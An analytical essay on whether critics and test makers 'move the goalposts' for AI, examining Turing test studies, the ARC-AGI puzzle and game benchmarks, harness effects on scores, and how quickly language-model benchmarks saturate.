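1. Did they say beforehand what a pass would mean? A person who promised that only a thinking machine could win at chess owes an explanation when an unthinking one wins. A person who always doubted it doesn't.
2. Do they concede the old result? An honest reviser can say what the machine achieved and which earlier belief was wrong.
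3. Have they fixed the new pass mark in advance? If not, they can reject the next success as well.
4. Would they hold people to the same standard? Scientific American mocks the demand that a humanlike machine should solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market. Hardly any human could do all three.

Nobody asks a chess grandmaster to prove that she can hold a conversation, because we already know that people who play chess well can talk. In people these abilities usually occur together, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. It's therefore reasonable to draw different conclusions about a person and a machine from the same score, and to test the machine for abilities that we take for granted in the person. But it would be unreasonable to reject the machine for failing at something that most people also fail at.

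Hofstadter handled the chess case well, because he made a clear prediction and later admitted that he had been wrong. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which made Tesler's theorem famous, predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Critics who just dismissed Deep Blue as "brute force" did worse, because they neither admitted an earlier mistake nor named anything a machine could do to change their minds. On the evidence, people were right to stop treating chess as a mark of general intelligence, but they had no good reason to deny that Deep Blue was very good at something difficult.

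### The Turing test after GPT-4.5

Even careful Turing tests of language models, such as those run by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, give verdicts that depend heavily on the pass mark. In their early experiments, each interrogator talked to a single partner and then judged whether it was a human or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best instructions to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%. They concluded that GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a controlled version in which GPT-4 scored 54% and people 67%, and they reported a pass. GPT-4 scored close to half and well below people both times, so the verdict changed more because of a different pass mark than because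 of the four extra points.

They then used Turing's original arrangement, which has a natural pass mark. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side and must decide which is the person, so a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. A preprint of the results appeared in 2025, and *PNAS* published the study on 19 May 2026, according to Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the design. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and others recruited online. Interrogators used a split screen that looked like a messaging app and decided after five minutes, or after 15 in a separate replication. Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them what sort of person to play. The study also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot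 from the 1960s.

| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If it had been a perfect imitation, they would have done so only about half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa's 56%, which was statistically no different from chance, better fits a machine that is indistinguishable from a person. This supports an objection by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, that the test reveals more about human assumptions than about intelligence.

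The persona is another weak point. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* describes it as a young, introverted character who spends too much time online, and argues that the models may owe their success to this conversational style. Without the persona, both models fell below half. Bergen partly accepts this criticism, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. The result therefore partly reflects the skill of the people who wrote the prompt.

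*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the results cover typed chats of a few minutes with strangers, and that the researchers didn't recruit interrogators for their skill at exposing machines. These are fair limits, though the short chats are less of a worry because UC San Diego reports that models also passed in a 15-minute replication.

Many of the people who now want a different test stated their doubts long before a machine passed this one. Block published his argument in 1981. *The flawed Turing test*, a 2013 post, argued that a pass would be impressive from a machine designed to track rats across a city, but much less so from one built to pass the test. The post predicted that the first machines to pass would be purpose-built. GPT-4.5 was a general-purpose model, which makes its success more impressive than the post predicted, although its persona prompt was written for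 the test. Jones and Bergen wrote in 2023 that intelligence, narrowly conceived, wasn't enough to pass, because interrogators relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%). So when Bergen says in 2026 that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, he isn't changing his position because a machine passed.

Sceptics also vary in how readily they concede the result. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), which appeared within weeks of the preprint, suggested that the test's historical role was ending. The paper openly accepts that GPT-4.5 passed the original version, which counts against the suspicion its timing raises. It then uses its own Turing test on art criticism to examine understanding and the evaluation of creativity.

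A demand for a longer test with better interrogators is also legitimate if the person making it sets the terms now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a pass would be stronger evidence with changes such as longer questioning, more skilled participants and more sessions. Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment supports using experienced interrogators, since people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting them. Turing expected a harder version to take longer to pass, and once said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed an unrestricted test.

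A sceptic who insists that a machine must fool interrogators almost every time is setting a standard that people don't meet. People convinced interrogators that they were human only two-thirds of the time in the 2024 experiment, and only 27% of the time when interrogators had to choose between them and GPT-4.5.

*The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023) is an example of an open proposal for a harder test. Four to six players, at least one of them an AI, think of words that start with a given letter and fit categories such as foods or films. They argue over doubtful words and vote on them. A unique word earns two points, a word that another player also wrote earns one, and a rejected word earns nothing. The game ends after a set time, for instance half an hour, or once someone reaches 21 points, and the highest score wins. Everyone knows which players are AIs, so an AI has to persuade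 people without pretending to be human.

The rules are the same for humans and machines, and the players agree on the winning score before they start. Kennedy and Phillips also say that a win would show that the machine can influence how people use categories, not that it is fully intelligent. Their case for abandoning the Turing test is weaker. They cite the cognitive scientist Robert French for the view that the test is too easy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that no machine will ever pass it.

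### Lowering the bar

Enthusiasts can move goalposts too, by making the target easier or by claiming that a different achievement meets the original one. Hauser's 2001 paper may be an example. Turing had also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Hauser argued that this had largely come true, and that it "amply confirms" that computers already think in some manner. But people may have started to use the word more loosely. If so, the change in usage reflects a lower standard for "thinking" and is little evidence that computers think.

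Another way to lower the standard is to abandon a test that machines keep failing. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) proposed giving up the attempt to pass the Turing test and accepting computers as sophisticated sources of information. This change of goal was reasonable and openly stated. It would have become a moved goalpost only if someone had later claimed that a good source of information was the thinking machine the test was meant to find.

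The label "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, leaves much more room for this. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, and it became popular in the 2000s as a contrast to systems that did a single task, such as filtering spam. *Summits and Goalposts* relays the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's argument that the term was more useful when the technology was far away. The best systems now satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so anyone who wants to announce or deny AGI can pick a definition that supports the claim.

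Money can depend on the choice of criterion. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American reports that under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft kept the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in its products until OpenAI said it had reached AGI, and that an expert panel would have to verify any such claim. The panel makes it harder for OpenAI to judge its own success, but the definition still leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and whether physical work counts. If the experts settle those points only after OpenAI makes its claim, they will choose the criterion already knowing what the system can do.

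The four checks also apply, with little change, to a company that announces AGI. The company should be able to show that it stated its definition and measurements beforehand, and it should concede that its system still fails more demanding definitions. The check about people counts against the company if a new employee learns a job from a few weeks of practice but the system needs engineers to rebuild its instructions for every task, because the company is then giving the machine help that it wouldn't give a person.

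### Where the checks give no clear verdict

It is sometimes impossible to say what passing a test was supposed to mean. Turing offered his game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People have often treated fooling 30% of interrogators as the pass mark. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at an event in London and was reported to have passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was very small and that Turing gave his numbers as a prediction and did not make them part of the test.

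Turing's figures would also make a poor pass mark, because both modern models in the *PNAS* study met the 70% figure even without a persona, and ELIZA missed it by only seven points. Turing never said how much a given level of success should raise our confidence, so asking for a stricter version now neither follows nor breaks a standard he set.

Criteria that nobody knows how to test are a different problem. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) accept that chatbots apparently use language as well as people do. They argue that the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, also require invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that chatbots currently lack embodiment and, it seems, awareness. They concede the old result and offer a positive account, so they do well on those two checks.

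The demand for embodiment is also old. More than thirty years before GPT-4.5 passed the ordinary Turing test, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called for a Total Turing Test, which would cover a robot's ability to sense and act as well as its use of language. But *Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hauser, 1993) objects that Harnad also held that no behaviour gives even probable grounds for attributing thought, because the only evidence of consciousness is private experience. If that's true, neither a robot's behaviour nor a chatbot's can be evidence of thought, so the harder test doesn't help.

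Awareness is harder still. In the film that Kaas discusses, a scientist asks a computer whether it can prove that it is self-aware, and the computer asks him whether he can. There is no agreed test for awareness, so a critic who requires it can't set a pass mark, and no person has ever had to meet one. The critic may be sincere, and awareness may matter, even though the requirement looks like evasion when judged by the checks alone.

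The checks also can't show why someone revised a test, because a person determined to protect human uniqueness can still design a good experiment with a fixed pass mark, and an honest researcher can propose a vague test. The quality of the new test matters more than the designer's motive in deciding whether to use it. The motive becomes relevant when machines pass the new test too, and by then there will be a record of what the designer said a pass would show.

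## Did the ARC-AGI tests move the goalposts?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that compare how well people and machines work out unfamiliar rules. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation he started with Mike Knoop, released a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. Leading models scored 3% or less on each new version when it came out, but passed 90% on version 2 in little more than a year and on version 3 in under six months, though the version 3 figure depends on how the test is run.

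The foundation plans to release a new version every year up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop. This schedule would also suit anyone who wanted machines to keep failing, so it is hard to tell whether the redesigns are justified or evasive.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from experience, allowing for what it already knew and how unfamiliar the task is. Suppose two people who have never played anything similar learn a new card game and end up equally good at it, but one needed five rounds and the other 5,000. On Chollet's definition,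 the first is more intelligent.

ARC-AGI puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, for instance that objects hold together and that a closed line has an inside. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". Suppose the first "before" has a green square outline in the middle of a black grid, and in the "after" the black cells inside the outline are yellow. The rule might be to colour the middle of the grid, the inside of any square, or any area that a green line encloses. In the second pair the outline sits in a corner and its inside still turns yellow, so the rule can't be to colour the middle of the grid. In the third pair a lopsided green loop fills with yellow, while the inside of a loop with a gap stays black. Only the rule about enclosed areas fits all three pairs. The test-taker then gets a new "before" and has to produce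 the "after" with every cell correct.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical training.

### Versions 1 and 2

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on version 3 of the test, also covers the history of the first two versions. In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest on version 1, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, so most of the relevant knowledge came from its programmers. In 2024, a contest entry reached 53.5% with models that trained further on the examples in each puzzle. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing.

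The human baseline for version 1 is modest. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases.

Version 2 kept the grids but made the rules harder to find. A puzzle may require several steps, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the test-taker must work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 for version 1. The designers tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average person's score as 60%. The released version of o3 got 3.0% in spring 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, and its successor GPT-6 Astra has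 since scored 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for replacing these tests. First, models really did improve. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, solved puzzles that older language models still mostly fail. Second, ARC Prize suspects that models have been trained on puzzles similar to those in the tests. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The official puzzles then contain little that is new to the model, even if they stay secret.

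As evidence, ARC Prize quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet Gemini wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, matching ARC-AGI's colour code. Gemini had evidently seen ARC data. But the data and the colour code are public, so it is not surprising that Gemini recognised them, and the example doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

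### Version 3

In version 3, the test-taker plays simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells without instructions. It has to learn what the controls do by trying them, guess what counts as winning, and then win a series of increasingly difficult levels. Chollet's first two versions supplied examples from which to infer a rule, but in version 3 the player has to gather its own evidence, an ability ARC Prize considers a separate part of intelligence.

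The scoring follows the 2019 definition fairly closely. For each level, the scorer divides a human baseline by the number of actions the system took, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. Later levels count for more.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of those people finished every level. ARC Prize's launch statement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported the result: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

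The 100% means that somebody could finish each game, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people on the 25 public games, of which 145, or about 42%, succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%.

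The baseline was also too strict at first. It used the second-best player on each level, so a machine that played as well as a typical successful player would have scored well below 100%. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who completed the level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. Under the new rule, the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

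### One model, two scores

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools during a test. ARC Prize said at launch that official scores would not come from harnesses built for these games, because people can put a lot of their own intelligence into one. It had good evidence for this worry. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game.

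In July 2026 OpenAI raised a different objection. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a summary, as it does in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

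When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games, which developers don't get to see:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
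|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning matters a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Surprisingly, under the Standard harness, no reasoning works better than a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which it keeps.

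OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness. The other two scores came from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol is Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

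ARC Prize now publishes both results and treats them as answers to separate questions. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

The 62.7% score is better for ranking models from different companies, but 99.9% seems fairer for deciding whether a machine can learn these games as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize compares its official test to a person who walks into the test centre with no preparation, but that person remembers what she was thinking one move ago. OpenAI's settings give the model something like this memory. They contain no advice about the games, so the Duke harness's failure to carry over from one game to another is little reason to reject them.

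Astra's 99.9% score measures efficiency only in actions. In its maximum-effort run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for a win. The action count also excludes whatever Astra learned from similar games in training. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones to limit that advantage, but outsiders can't tell how much remains.

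### The critics' case

ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, so low scores at launch mostly show that it is good at finding models' weaknesses. If designers look for tasks that current models fail, the first score will be low however capable the models are. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and helped settle open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI, but it still scored 7.8%.

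The designers also learned from early attempts by machines. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that random search could beat some of the preview games, so the foundation set out to make later games more resistant to it. In the final version, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels. This change is defensible because random search isn't efficient learning, and people could still finish the games.

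On the forum Hacker News in March 2026, commenters objected to *ARC-AGI-3*'s strict baseline, squared penalty and lack of a harness. One complained that people see a picture while a model gets a block of text. Chollet replied that the testers were ordinary people, many of them out of work, and that a general intelligence which needs a harness can make its own. The text format can't be the main obstacle, since models have won games through it. But Chollet's argument about harnesses is weaker for memory, because people don't have to build their own memory before they take a test.

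A more basic objection is that test makers who can always release another version never have to concede that AI has caught up. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". In his December 2024 post on o3's result, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Machines could in principle meet that condition, but in practice the people who look for such tasks also decide when to stop looking, and they have set up a foundation to find more.

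But they can't choose any task they like, because people have to find it easy, and that is getting harder to arrange:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds per puzzle | 5 minutes per puzzle | 8 minutes per completed game |
| Average human score | 64% | 60% | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Early AI score | 20% (2020) | 3% (2025) | 0.5% (2026) |
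| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The human scores come from different kinds of test, so the decline is only suggestive. Still, CAPTCHA designers ran into the same problem when people began to fail puzzles that programs could solve. A game that two out of 14 people finish is already hard to call easy for people. If ARC Prize can find tasks that defeat machines only by choosing ones that most people fail, it no longer meets Chollet's own criterion.

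### Applying the checks

The four checks for a moved goalpost are whether the testers said beforehand what a pass would mean, conceded the old result, set the new pass mark in advance, and held people to the same standard.

Version 1 has the weakest record on the first check. Chollet claimed in 2019 that it could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to reason about new problems. Models now score far above the average online worker, though on a different set of puzzles, and ARC Prize credits them with "non-zero" fluid intelligence. This is a real concession, but smaller than the 2019 claim would suggest, and one model's knowledge of a colour code doesn't adequately explain the gap. Chollet did not promise that a pass would mean AGI, but his clearest statement that it wouldn't appeared alongside o3's result, and putting "AGI" in the benchmark's name encouraged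 people to think it would.

By the time version 2 came out, Chollet had stated his criterion for AGI. He had also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the new puzzles and that a smart person would score above 95% without training. o3 did score well below 30%. The average person scored 60%, which doesn't test the prediction about smart people but does make "easy for people" seem a generous description. Chollet had early data when he made the predictions, so they were not very risky.

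ARC Prize began showing version 3 in July 2025, a year before GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2, so it can't have invented the new test to avoid conceding that score.

The foundation has openly conceded the result on version 3, saying that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" in action efficiency. It also admits that it had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they won, and that this was wrong for the best models. The pass mark was public from the start, and the only change to it, in April, made the test slightly easier for machines.

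ARC Prize still denies that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI. Yet when it released its human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." These positions are compatible, because if efficient learning in simple games is a necessary part of general intelligence, failing the test rules out AGI but passing it doesn't establish AGI. Passing is still evidence of general intelligence, and ARC Prize accepts this when it calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

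It is less clear how much the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on the games reflects general ability. If the games measure something general, there should also be large gains on other tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. These mixed results are a better reason for caution about the 99.9% than the choice of harness.

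The redesigns of ARC-AGI for versions 2 and 3 were both justified, and the accusation of moving the goalposts is wrong about the tests themselves. It is partly right about the publicity, which put "Humans score 100%" next to a machine score on a different scale and so held machines to a standard that most of the people who took the tests didn't meet.

By early October 2026, ARC Prize had not released a version 4. It says it is exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation", the first of which means AI that improves itself. Most people can't redesign their own minds or make an original scientific discovery on demand. A test of either ability might be worth having, but if ARC Prize used a machine's failure on it to deny that AGI had arrived, it would be abandoning Chollet's criterion, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be fair.

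## How fast are language-model benchmarks outgrown?

Models outgrew the second version of ARC-AGI in little more than a year. The record is longer for tests of reading, general knowledge and mathematics, where researchers have replaced one well-known benchmark after another since 2018. The dates and scores give a rough idea of how long a benchmark lasts.

### From sentence pairs to graduate science

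*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tasks into one test of how well a system understands English. In one kind of task, the system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Every shop in the village was shut" implies that the village bakery was shut, but not that it was Sunday. Developers trained their system on examples of each task and sent its answers to a server, which held the private answer key and returned a single score. *State-of-the-Art*, a study of benchmarking culture, calls this score a somewhat arbitrary choice because it averages the tasks with equal weight.

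The best system in the GLUE paper scored 70.0. Scores rose quickly once developers began training models on large amounts of ordinary text before training them on particular tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that systems had overtaken non-expert humans little more than a year after GLUE came out. By July 2019 the top score was 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people.

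SuperGLUE kept GLUE's single score and public leaderboard but used harder tasks. At its release, the best baseline scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. In January 2021, 20 months later, Microsoft's DeBERTa passed people with 90.3. This set a pattern in which a new test put models well below people again, and models took a year or two to catch up.

GLUE and SuperGLUE were designed for systems trained on each task. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so a test no longer needed to come with thousands of practice items. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a test for this kind of model, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing would earn 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and they estimated that experts in each subject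 would score about 90%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, two and a half years after MMLU came out.

MMLU is harder than SuperGLUE, but it also measures something different. A SuperGLUE task usually tests whether a model understands a passage it is given, whereas an MMLU question on law requires the model to know the law already. A model's scores on the two therefore can't show how much it improved at any one thing.

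GPQA, released in November 2023, is a multiple-choice test like MMLU. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions in their subject. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour on a typical question. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the best-checked questions, GPT-4 scored 38.8% in the original paper, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 87.7% in 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credited GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but called it "clearly saturated".

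MMLU-Pro, from June 2024, offers up to ten answers per question instead of MMLU's four, so a model that guesses gets only about 10% right. It also drops easy questions and adds ones that require more reasoning. But OpenAI's GPT-4o already scored 72.6% in the paper that introduced the test, which left much less room for improvement than on GPQA. Seven months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 84.0% for its R1 model.

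### From school problems to research mathematics

The mathematics benchmark MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, appeared in March 2021. That October, OpenAI published GSM8K, an easier test on which models could score higher, and explained that MATH was too difficult to measure progress well with the models of the time.

OpenAI's best system solved 55% of the GSM8K problems, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve solved 60%. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92%. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of GSM8K's practice set, and Bean and colleagues noted that models have done markedly worse on fresh questions of the same kind. The 37-point rise therefore overstates the gain in reasoning by an unknown amount. Models still get a few GSM8K questions wrong. Epoch AI describes one that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro regularly misses, though it also misleads people and was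 probably not meant as a trick.

Once models were scoring close to 100% on GSM8K, developers paid more attention to MATH. The best model in the paper that introduced it, a version of GPT-2, had solved 6.9% of the problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score in June 2022. The median forecast was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3% that month. OpenAI's o3 later scored 99.2% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems.

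In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, which it designed to be much harder. Mathematicians wrote new problems that can take a specialist hours or days, and Epoch AI kept most of them private. Models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

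Between those two results, Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems and reduced the set to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But these changes can explain very little of the rise. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers, and three out of 43 is only 7%. Corrected answer keys might have added a few more correct answers, but they could not have added dozens.

Epoch AI has also started a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. This test isn't limited to what experts can already solve, but it may not produce a simple percentage for comparing models.

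### Is the pace increasing?

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score | Time from release to later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% | 30 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 99.2% (MATH-500) | 49 months |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55% | 92% | 17 months |
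| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% | 20 months |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% | 84.0% | 7 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (corrected set) | 14 months |

The times in the last column do not get steadily shorter. GLUE lasted about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4, and SuperGLUE as long as GPQA. The endpoints also differ, since GLUE's later score is just above human level and MATH's is close to 100%.

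But the problems have become far harder. GLUE tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another, while Tier 4 contains problems that would occupy a research mathematician. If benchmarks now need much harder problems to stay useful for the same year or two, progress may be speeding up even though benchmark lifespans are not shrinking.

The logit scale from the Rasch model allows a rough comparison of two of the rows. On MATH, scores rose from 6.9% to 99.2%, or about 7.4 logits, over 49 months. On Tier 4, they rose from 5% to 97.6%, or about 6.7 logits, over 14 months, which is roughly three times as fast. This comparison treats all problems in a test as equally hard and ignores both the corrections and the far greater computing power that developers now use per problem. It also depends heavily on the last few problems: if Astra had scored 95% instead of 97.6%, the rise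 on Tier 4 would have been 5.9 logits.

These eight benchmarks are also famous partly because models outgrew them. A table like this leaves out tests that everyone ignored and tests on which models still score poorly, so estimating how common saturation is requires a larger sample.

### Sixty benchmarks and one index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) assembled a sample of 60 text-based benchmarks. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring method and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added some widely cited benchmarks and others from underrepresented categories. The sample includes GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 and FrontierMath.

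The conference talk *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* if the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the test allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is *stagnant*. Suppose the five best models all score between 40% and 41% on a test where 98% is possible. They may all lack the same ability, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. The slides give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that can end this way.

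To measure how tightly the best scores cluster, Akhtar and colleagues compare the first and fifth models on each leaderboard:

S = exp(-R²), where R = (first score - fifth score) / standard error of the difference

If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and the *saturation index* S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error, S falls towards 0. Saturation is "high" if S is at least 0.7 and "very high" if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation.

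The sample represents tests that developers and researchers use, so the result does not mean that half of all benchmarks are saturated. Popular tests have had more time and attention from developers, which probably raises the proportion that are saturated. But companies may stop reporting a test once everyone does well on it, which would lower the proportion.

### How many items are there in a test of 1,000?

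The usual formula for the standard error of the difference between two scores is √([p(1-p) + q(1-q)] / n), where p and q are the scores as proportions and n is the number of items. Inside the square root, Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead of n, so a 1,000-item test gets the standard error of a test with about 32 items.

Suppose the first model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth scores 93%. Using √n as the sample size, the standard error of the difference is 6.0 points, so R is 0.34 and S is 0.89, which counts as high saturation. Using all 1,000 items, the same answers give a standard error of 1.1 points, an R of 1.88 and an S of 0.03, near the bottom of the "low" band.

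Akhtar and colleagues publish enough figures for some of their benchmarks to repeat the calculation:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
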